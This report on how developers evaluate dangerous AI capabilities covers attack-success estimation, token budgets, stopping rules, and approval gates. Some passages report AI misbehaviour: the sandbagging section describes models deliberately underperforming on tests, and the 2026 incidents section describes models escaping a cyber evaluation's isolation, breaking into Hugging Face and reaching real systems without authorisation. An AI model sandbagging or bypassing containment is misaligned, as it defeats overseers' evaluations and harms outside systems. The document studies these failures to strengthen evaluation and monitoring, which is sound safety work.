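If an agent has a 20% chance at each of four steps, its chance of completing the task is 0.2^4, or 1 in 625. Ten attempts at each step, or 40 short runs, would produce about eight successes in total, enough for a rough estimate.

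In the second method, expert best-of-N, the model proposes several next moves at each point, and the evaluator lists them from most to least probable. An expert picks the first move on the list that would make progress. If that is number i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1 / (i(i + 1)).

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten multi-step tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish to measure its true success rate, and sampled each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When any correct final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven tasks. The milestone method consistently underestimated the true rate because agents had found other routes to the answer.

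The expert method did worse. Its estimates had little correlation with the true success rates and were too low on every task. The weighting explains much of this, because each choice halves the estimate even if the model's most probable move is right every time. Ten easy choices therefore reduce the estimate to 1 in 1,024.

Ten tasks with two old models aren't enough to show how large the error would be today. But both methods tend to make a model look safer than it is, and the cause of the milestone method's error also applies to dangerous tasks, since there is usually more than one way to break into a network.

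#### What a run of failures proves

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. They took a task that Phuong and colleagues had used, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones.

An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time (0.912^40). An evaluator who sees 40 failures can therefore rule out a higher chance with 97.5% confidence, if the chance is the same at every milestone. An agent with an 8.8% chance would pass four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 tries.

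Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also allowed for unequal chances and worked out how many attempts an attacker could make before the overall chance of success might exceed 1%. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a mathematical proof shows that the limit is at least 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof shows that it is at least 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10.

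In many cyberattacks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because an intruder who has taken over one machine can often keep that access while trying to reach the next. In those attacks, the same 40 failures give very little reassurance. Both limits also assume that the goal can't be reached by another route and that the agent does no better in a real attack than from the evaluator's prepared starting points. The evaluation tests neither assumption, and Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the first.

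Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from statistics, including weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues have since adapted this method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). The evaluator starts many answers at once and regularly moves the remaining budget to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to reach the rare result, based on signals inside the model. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, this was more efficient than ordinary repeated sampling.

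*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which makes the rare result more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate to account for this. For most of the harmful requests tested, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. But the estimates are of how often a model gives a harmful answer to a single request, so they don't establish that the method would work for an attack that takes hours and hundreds of steps.

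### Why a capable model may score badly

Some false negatives come from ordinary faults in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% with several. Small token budgets can cause similar misses.

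Even when every model scores zero on a task, the cause may be a fault in the task. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 agent tasks that no agent had passed honestly. It warns that a low pass rate does not prove that a task is difficult, since reviewers rejected many candidate tasks that agents had failed because of faults such as ambiguous instructions and broken checking programs.

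#### Sandbagging and recognising a test

A model could also perform badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model might recognise a hacking test and do poorly on it, leading the developer to apply weaker security, but they don't test this experimentally. Bova and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Apollo Research on experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests. Apollo's researchers had given the models a goal in their instructions, so the results show that models could do this but not how often they would under normal conditions.

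A model that recognises a test gives a misleading score only if it behaves differently as a result. It might try harder, refuse more often or deliberately fail (sandbag). Sandbagging is especially damaging to a screen because it makes the sensitivity figure unreliable. A cheap test that catches 95% of dangerous models when they try their best may catch none that sandbag.

One cheap check is to compare the model with its predecessors on basic skills. According to METR (2024), a new model should not be noticeably worse than earlier ones at following instructions, using tools correctly or making a reasonable attempt at the task. A drop suggests something is wrong with the elicitation. But a model that sandbags only on hacking or biology questions would pass this check, so the evaluator should also look for a large gap between its scores on those questions and its scores on harmless ones of similar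 difficulty.

Further training on the dangerous task may make a sandbagging model show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws. They doubt it would work for a type of attack that no human has discovered, because nobody could supply the training examples.

#### Leaked questions

If test questions leak into the training data, the model can answer from memory. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task in which the model has to find a flaw in some code. If the model saw that flaw during training, the test no longer measures whether it can discover new ones. Keeping some tasks secret reduces this risk, but Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which 12 either kept no tasks secret or kept back the wrong kind.

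Leaked test questions immediately raise scores, which causes false alarms, but they can also cause misses later. If older models had seen the questions, their scores are too high, and a more capable new model that hasn't seen them may appear no better. An evaluator who knows about the leak may also dismiss a high score that reflects real ability. And a developer could train a model to refuse the known questions while leaving the underlying skill intact.

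The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, recommends keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time so that developers can't game them. Gekker and colleagues note that one precaution, cutting off internet access, stops the model from looking up the answer but may also make the test underestimate what the model could do for real attackers, who usually have the internet.

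### Lower cut-offs

The simplest way to reduce misses is to flag models at a lower score. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set warning scores in advance for this kind of purpose. In the third row of the table, a lower cut-off raises sensitivity from 95% to 99% and doubles the false positive rate to 40%. The yearly cost rises by about $3.7 million, and the developer misses 0.16 fewer dangerous versions a year. Preventing a miss therefore costs about $23 million, less than half the $50 million of harm assumed earlier, so the lower cut-off is worth having.

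Lowering the threshold further would eventually do more harm than good. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation can restrict a useful model for no good reason, and that people may have stopped trusting the evaluation by the time a real danger appears. They recommend testing both at the threshold and within a margin around it, which helps the evaluator see how close a model is to the threshold. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that more precise measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

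A lower cut-off helps most with models that score just below the old one. It won't catch a model whose score is close to zero because its tools are broken or it is sandbagging.

### Random full tests of cleared models

To find such misses, the developer has to run the full test on some models the screen has cleared, and choose at least some of them at random. This is a proposal rather than established practice for dangerous capabilities. Ndzomga similarly recommends full runs for ordinary benchmarks when evaluators set up the shortened test, when they check it for drift, and when models make a major advance. OpenAI's periodic Deep Dives have a similar aim, though the company doesn't promise to choose models at random.

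Testing cleared versions at random is expensive and rarely finds a dangerous one. Suppose the developer in the example fully tests 3 of its 29 cleared versions each year, for $1.5 million. With the 95% screen, it would find a missed dangerous version about once every 48 years. With the 70% screen, it would find one about every eight years, so it would take too long to learn that the screen is poor. After ten years and 30 clean results, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of cleared versions are dangerous.

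Several changes would make the audits more informative:

- Developers could pool their results. Ten developers with similar screens would collect 30 audits in one year instead of ten.
- The developer could audit more of the cleared versions that worry it most, such as those with scores just below the cut-off or an unexpected gap between general and dangerous skills. It should still choose some at random, because a model that sandbags well may not look suspicious.
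- Some audits could use a mid-priced test with better tools and further training, which would allow more of them for the same money.

A cheaper check is to run the screen on models that full testing has already found to be dangerous. At $5,000 each, 59 such runs would cost $295,000. The result will overstate how many dangerous models the screen catches if those models got a full test only because the same screen had flagged them. Random audits avoid this bias, so even a few dangerous models found that way are valuable for testing a new screen.

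The decision rule above undervalues audits because it counts only the harm from the version under test. An audit that finds a miss also shows that the screening has a fault, which may have affected other models. Until the developer finds that fault, it should treat every version that the same screen cleared as untested, starting with versions from the same base model and those already in public use.

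## How much compute should an elicitation run get, and when should it stop?

Even a full test can clear a dangerous model if the evaluator ends it too soon. Every run has a limit on tokens, time or money, and the evaluator has to set that limit without knowing how much the model needs. AISI's June 2026 study offers the best evidence so far on what evaluators miss because of such limits.

### What AISI found when it raised the caps

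McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made ten attempts at every task, half of them with feedback on its answers. The researchers then added AISI's existing results from two cyber tests, with five attempts per task. Ten models had taken the capture-the-flag tasks and five "The Last Ones", so the study covered 12 different models in all.

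In the table, the usual budget is the most that published evaluations commonly allow per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast a score was still growing at the cap with

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

and treated anything below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as a flat curve.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cap per attempt | Usual budget | Average gain above the usual budget | Curve at the cap |
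|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 10 million | 7.3 million | 1.3 points | All six models still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 30 million | 16 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 points | Two oldest models flattened early, newer ones mostly rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 points | Most models flat, but only above the usual budget |
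| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 points | All six flat within the usual budget |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | 50 million | Varies | No average reported | All ten models still rising |
| "The Last Ones" | 1 | 100 million | Varies | No average reported | Three of five models still rising |

A model counts as "still rising" if the last doubling of tokens adds as little as 0.3 points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, two late successes in 355 attempts would be enough. The label shows that the evaluator hasn't found where the curve levels off, but it doesn't show that raising the token cap would add much to the score.

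Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there are small. Published evaluations already allow millions of tokens on these tasks, so most of the improvement comes within the usual budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%.

In the cyber tests, models solved about 8% of the narrow tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. An evaluator who capped runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

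#### Newer models

AISI estimates that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete with 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend in task length across models released in the year before the study is also about 60% steeper at the higher cap, so an evaluator who never raises the cap will underestimate how fast capability is growing.

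McFadyen and colleagues examined why newer models had larger gains. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks with more than one task, solved those tasks more reliably on five, and used fewer output tokens per solution on four. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

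#### Feedback and repeated attempts

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting a model submit further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

Even the scores without feedback are somewhat too high, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. An attacker who can't check the answers wouldn't know which one to use.

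The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points on the software and mathematics tasks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts. Tasks in which a model builds on earlier steps seem to need long attempts first, and repeats only once each attempt is long enough to succeed.

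All these results come from one simple scaffold, and the FrontierMath sample has only twelve tasks. McFadyen and colleagues present the results as a conservative estimate of what extra compute can do.

#### Task length and tokens

The time a person needs for a task gives some guidance on the cap. AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against human time for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The token count rises with human time as a power law, with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

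Those round numbers rise faster than the exponent suggests. If tokens grow in proportion to human time, a task sixty times as long needs sixty times the tokens, so a few thousand would become a few hundred thousand. AISI had not yet published the full analysis, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. "The Last Ones" provides a rough check. Its minimum of 30 million tokens for about 20 hours of expert work is 1.5 million per human hour. At that rate, a 2.5-million-token cap is too low for tasks that take an expert much longer than an hour and a half.

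Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why running costs rise. Models take on larger tasks, and they use more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. An evaluator needs to consider both when capping a run's compute, because the size of the task sets the lowest cap worth paying for, and the curve of performance against compute for that task shows whether a higher cap helps.

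### Failures at the limit

Statisticians call an observation censored when the measurement ends before the event of interest. If a medical study closes after five years, its researchers know only that the remaining patients lived at least that long. Similarly, when an elicitation run fails at a cap of 50 million tokens, the evaluator knows that 50 million wasn't enough on that attempt, but can't tell whether 51 million would have been enough or whether the model would have failed with any amount.

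A failed run is more informative if the model had started repeating itself, because more tokens alone would probably have done little to help. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when another model judged that at least three answers in a row meant the same thing. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended this way, while about a third of TerminalBench runs used up their tokens. However, this rule could also end a run just before the model found a new idea.

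Evaluators can allow for censoring when they calculate a success rate. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts with a 50-million cap. One succeeds at 12 million tokens, two end at 15 million because the practice network crashes, two succeed at 20 and 41 million, and five reach the cap. Three successes in ten is 30%. However, the crashed runs had no chance to succeed later, so they should count only up to 15 million. The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medical research, multiplies the share of active runs that remain unsolved after each success:

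share unsolved at 50 million = 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 ≈ 0.64

The estimated success rate is therefore 36%. The method gives no estimate beyond 50 million tokens. It also assumes that any runs stopped early were stopped for reasons unrelated to their chance of success, so it fails if the evaluator stops runs because they look hopeless.

Readers often can't make any such correction. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 published accounts of these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

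### What more money bought on the Erdős problems

A mathematics benchmark shows how much a verdict can depend on the cap. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The problems don't test dangerous capabilities, but the automatic check makes successes unusually clear.

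Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. The other 338 of the 340 attempts ran out of budget, so their results were censored, meaning they don't show whether the model would have succeeded with more. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. With a limit of $200, it would also have scored zero, and the benchmark would have shown no difference between the five models.

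Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for a total of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The table shows how many of its solutions would have fitted within lower limits.

| Problem | Attempts | Solutions costing up to $200 | Up to $300 | At any cost |
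|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 548 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 571 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Spending about eleven times as much money solved two and a half times as many problems. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI varied the settings and gave some problems more attempts than others. Adamczewski and Bloom don't treat the five solved problems as a benchmark score.

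One of the extra solutions came from a pricing error. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the researchers measured spending at an older model's prices. Astra cost about twice as much, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually used $545 to $572. During this run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but the researchers later excluded that result from the score. The correction is imperfect because Astra had paced its work by a budget display that showed the wrong amount.

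Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, reports that by 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Larger budgets may explain this, but so may different models or methods. Still, anyone who had taken the September failures as proof that the problems were out of reach for AI would soon have been wrong about many of them.

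### Choosing a budget

One approach is to give the model as much compute as an attacker could afford. Suppose the attacker has $10,000 and tokens cost $1 per million. That buys 200 attempts of 50 million tokens each, and the attacker can use them all on one target. An evaluator who spreads the same $10,000 over 71 tasks can afford fewer than three such attempts per task. To match the attacker, the evaluator therefore has to budget the full $10,000 for each task.

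The main objection is that nobody knows what attackers will spend, and falling prices keep changing what they can buy. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across the whole range of spending, to show both what a well-funded attacker might achieve and what people with little money can already do.

Another approach is to raise the budget until performance levels off, which avoids guessing about attackers. AISI is working on such "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model complete new tasks. There is some reason to expect performance to level off eventually. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the research nonprofit MIRI, finds that it does so past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. METR (2026) also expects agents' scores to level off faster with spending than people's scores do on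 most current tasks.

Finding that stretch can be very expensive. In its earlier work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 5.4 points would mean raising the budget to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the same gain again would mean raising it to 200 million.

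A flat curve can also mislead, because a step limit or a scaffold that loses track of earlier work can stop a model from using more tokens, whatever its ability. On "The Last Ones", both the oldest and the newest model levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, apparently levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

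#### Cost per success

Irregular proposes a cheaper stopping point, the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that fail.

This number is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be a poor guide to the limit of a model's ability. Suppose the success rate p rises with the logarithm of the token budget B, so that p = a + b ln B, and every attempt uses its full budget. The number of tokens per success, B/p, is lowest where p = b. In AISI's example b is about 7.8 points, so the budget that minimises tokens per success is about 2.9 million tokens, at which the model succeeds only 7.8% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there would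 never see the 30% success rate. Real attempts end when they succeed, which makes the minimising budget somewhat larger but doesn't remove the problem.

#### Adding a safety margin

Developers can also test at a budget they can afford and add a margin, on the assumption that the model, or people's use of it, will improve. AISI's estimates suggest how large that margin might be. A 20-fold increase in tokens raised the task length from 2 to 14 hours, so task length grew roughly as the budget to the power of 0.65, and doubling the task length took about 2.9 times the tokens. If attackers might later use 500 million tokens instead of 50 million, the task length would rise from 14 hours to about 63 if the same trend continued.

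The objection is that this extends a curve far past the data. If the curve flattens at 100 million tokens, the margin is much too large and the developer restricts a model unnecessarily. If someone writes a much better scaffold, the margin may be too small.

Running some attempts above the planned budget gives better evidence for setting the margin. According to MIRI, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at the time of use to perform equally well. At that rate, giving today's model seven times the tokens would roughly imitate a model trained with four times the compute, which is the interval at which METR's template requires a new full evaluation. Today's model would probably still fall short on long tasks, where MIRI finds that larger models gain more from each token.

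These approaches work better together than alone. A developer could spend at least the attacker's budget, continue while the curve is clearly rising and money remains, and then add a margin for any gains a longer run might have found. This is a proposal, and no published framework prescribes it.

### Further training

More tokens don't help if a model refuses the task or handles its tools badly. Evaluators can then train the model further on similar tasks, as in METR's 2024 protocol, and test it on separate ones. The training may remove refusals, teach the model the format of its tools or bring out a skill it was hiding. This training needs a budget, as inference compute does. Evaluators can set it by training on growing amounts of data and stopping when the score on the separate tasks no longer improves.

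Training a model during elicitation may teach it a new skill rather than reveal an existing one. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone with a copy of the weights, or with permission to train the model through the developer's service, could train it the same way, so the result is a fair estimate of the threat they pose. It may overestimate the threat from an attacker who can only send prompts. Training also leaves the developer with a more dangerous version of the model to protect, and it doesn't show the most the model can do, because another team might have better data or methods.

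OpenAI applies this last point to all elicitation with its rule that a single round gives only a lower bound. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such evaluations is to find an upper bound. OpenAI is right that a run can show that a model can do something but not that it can't. But a developer needs an upper estimate, not just a lower bound, to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards. OpenAI accepts this in one case, where a model might be sandbagging and better elicitation can't overcome it. Its framework then suggests using a conservative upper estimate.

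### How many attempts are enough?

A long budget for each attempt doesn't make up for having few attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table uses AISI's average of about $10 per attempt for cyber runs with a 50-million cap.

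| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Cost for one task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $50 |
| 10 | 26% | $100 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $300 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $2,990 |

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four. An attacker who also made ten attempts against an equally difficult target could then succeed with a probability of up to 95%. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with m attempts has at most a 10% chance, the evaluator needs

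n = m × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28m

failures, or about 285 for an attacker with ten attempts. Doing this for all 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $200,000, so an evaluator would have to save it for the few tasks that matter most to the decision.

The Erdős results have the same weakness. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the problems that Astra never solved, or about three per problem. After three failures on a problem, the model's success rate on it could still plausibly be as high as 63%. Pooling the attempts suggests that the average rate across the 56 problems is probably below 2%, but a few of them could still be well within the model's ability.

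The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts with the same broken tool, or by a model that sandbags every time, are closer to a single attempt. Varying the prompts and scaffolds helps with the broken tool. The bound also applies only to the token cap the evaluator used, so 299 failures at 2.5 million tokens are weak evidence about attempts at 50 million.

### Caps and stopping rules

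A programme needs caps at several levels. A cap per attempt ends a run that is making no progress, and a cap per task prevents one hard problem from using money meant for the others. A cap for the whole programme limits total spending.

Releasing the budget in stages lets an evaluator spend more on the most promising unsolved tasks without raising the total. As calculated earlier, 71 tasks with five attempts each at 50 million tokens per attempt could use 17.75 billion tokens. An evaluator could instead start with two attempts per task at 10 million tokens each, which would use at most 1.42 billion. If 31 tasks remain unsolved, five attempts at each with 50 million tokens per attempt would use up to 7.75 billion. The eight most promising tasks still unsolved could then get ten attempts each at 100 million tokens per attempt, for up to 8 billion. The total is at most about 17.2 billion, slightly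 less than the single-stage plan, and the final stage gives those eight tasks twice as many attempts with twice as many tokens per attempt.

If the evaluator chooses those eight tasks only by the model's visible progress, the selection will leave out tasks the model could have solved through one sudden insight. The evaluator could instead choose six by progress and two at random from the rest. The evaluator should need approval to raise a cap beyond the plan, but not to move to a stage already in it.

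Evaluators should write down the stopping rules before the first run. For a dangerous capability, one verified success may be enough to end the search, since it shows that the model can do the task. An evaluator can stop for lack of progress if the last doubling of tokens brought no new solutions and most failed runs ended before the cap. Otherwise, elicitation continues until the budget runs out, and whether the model can do the task remains unknown.

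Without rules for when to stop, a team can stop when it likes the result. A model with a 5% success rate fails ten attempts in a row 60% of the time, so a team hoping for a low score could easily stop there and call the model incapable. Stopping at the first success and reporting successes divided by attempts overstates the success rate. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rate averages about 26%. When the rate matters, the evaluator can avoid this by running a fixed number of attempts.

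### What Inspect can enforce

Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, can enforce many of these caps. AISI's *Setting Limits* describes limits on clock time, working time, messages, tokens, turns (calls to the model) and cost, and evaluators can add their own. Each can apply to one attempt at a task, and most can also apply to an agent or a section of code. A token limit can count all tokens, only output tokens, or a weighted sum, such as all output tokens plus a tenth of input tokens.

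Several details affect what a cap really limits:

- Evaluators have to supply prices for the cost limit to work. As Epoch AI's accident shows, a wrong price gives a wrong cap.
- Inspect doesn't charge calls by its monitors and tool approvers to the token and cost limits, so the real cost of an attempt can exceed the cap.
- Working time leaves out waiting and can miss some background work. AISI therefore advises evaluators to set a clock-time limit as well.

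*Setting Limits* does not describe a cap for a whole programme. AISI's *inspect ai* lists the number of repeats as a separate setting, so an evaluator can calculate a ceiling on a run's spending in advance. A $60 limit per attempt, with ten repeats of each of 71 tasks, allows up to $42,600, excluding monitoring and other costs that don't count towards the limit. Capping the total spent on several such runs over a year requires a control outside these settings, such as a spending limit on the account that pays for the model.

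Inspect can also end tasks early based on previous scores, according to AISI's *Running Evals*. This saves money on easy tasks that a model keeps solving. On hard tasks, it could end the repeats before the rare success that a dangerous-capability test is meant to detect, so the evaluator should account for how many repeats such a success may take when setting the stopping condition.

### Reporting a capped result

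By default, Inspect still scores an attempt that reaches a limit, and the score is nearly always "incorrect". That is reasonable for a benchmark that measures what a model can do within a fixed budget. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, that score counts as evidence of safety even though the model might have succeeded with a higher limit.

Evaluators can report runs that reached a limit separately from runs that failed before it. For example, they might write that a model failed all ten attempts, each capped at 50 million tokens, that seven attempts reached the cap, and that scores on similar tasks were still rising. A decision-maker would then see that the cap limited spending and that the result is too weak to clear the model.

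In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A developer could adopt the same verdict, "not ruled out", by default whenever too many runs end at the compute cap, so that it could not clear a model just by spending less on the test.

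## When should an expensive run need human approval?

Even with a spending cap, some runs need a person's approval before they start. Cost is only one reason to require it, and often not the most important one.

### Reasons for a gate

An evaluator who spends $200,000 on one elicitation run can't spend it on another, so someone who sees the whole budget should compare the two runs. If the chosen run turns out to be a waste, the developer loses only the money.

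A run can also do damage outside the test. An agent trying to break into a practice network may reach a real one, and a laboratory study may expose participants to hazardous materials.

Further training during elicitation can leave the developer with a more dangerous version of the model, whose weights would be valuable to a thief. The danger remains after the run until someone deletes the weights.

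Finally, the findings may be sensitive. If a run succeeds, its transcripts may contain a working attack on real software or a usable laboratory plan. It is easier to decide before the run who may read them.

Price is a good guide only to the first of these concerns. AISI's long cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average, but a $10 attempt can be hazardous if the model has no safeguards and can reach the internet. Epoch AI, by contrast, spent more than $220,000 on the Erdős problems while seeking only mathematical proofs.

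A large run is still riskier than a small one of the same kind, because more agents work for longer. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives this as one reason for strict controls on its research (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The company once set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematics problem, far more than a typical customer would use.

A run can also be risky when its subject is harmless. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during a training task that only involved searching for information.

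A developer could therefore require approval whenever any one of these conditions holds (this list is a proposal):

- The expected cost is above the evaluation team's allowance.
- The model has reduced safeguards and can run code or use other tools.
- The run involves an internet connection, hazardous materials or human participants.
- Evaluators will train the model in a dangerous skill or train it to stop refusing.
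- A success would produce information that most of the company's staff should not see.

### How evaluations reached real systems in 2026

Models reached real outside systems several times during cyber evaluations in 2026, and the causes differed in ways that affect how an approval gate should be designed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) covers two of the cases. On 30 July the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards, as Anthropic intended, but an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

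On 4 August, AISI reported the accident mentioned in the first section. The model was Claude Mythos 5, again without its cyber safeguards, and this time the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

In OpenAI's July incident, its models escaped an internal cyber evaluation by bypassing the controls that separated it from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research systems. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible.

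An approver who only read the request would probably have stopped at most one of these runs. At AISI, people had chosen to connect the model to the internet, so an approver could have asked whether the test needed it. In Anthropic's cases, the request would have described an environment with no internet access, and only a check of the environment itself would have revealed the mistake. OpenAI's models exploited a flaw that the company didn't know about, so even a careful check might have missed it. The remaining protection was to notice the escape and stop the run.

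OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left time to stop them. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood, so the system may perform worse on an unfamiliar one.

### What OpenAI paused and restarted

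Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI barred frontier models in its research clusters from any run that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

Work on Astra and on cyber models had to meet the strictest security requirements, and in mid-August much of the Astra work was still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It makes sense to give evaluations the same priority, because pausing dangerous-capability tests leaves the developer knowing less about the model.

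The September incident led to another pause. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the agent's contact with the outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, staff stopped the work after another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed with the models disconnected from the internet.

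In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause a run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If that rule covered the September alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows. A stopping rule therefore needs a named person on duty with the authority to use it.

### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

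OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend). Before employees use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. In that work, the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before public release, OpenAI adds safety evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outside organisations. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

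These reviews control where a model may be used, but they don't amount to approval of each evaluation. Many dangerous-capability tests probably take place during research, before the first review.

Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced on 9 November, comes closer to a gate on individual runs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations, must be linked to an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If someone withdraws permission, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

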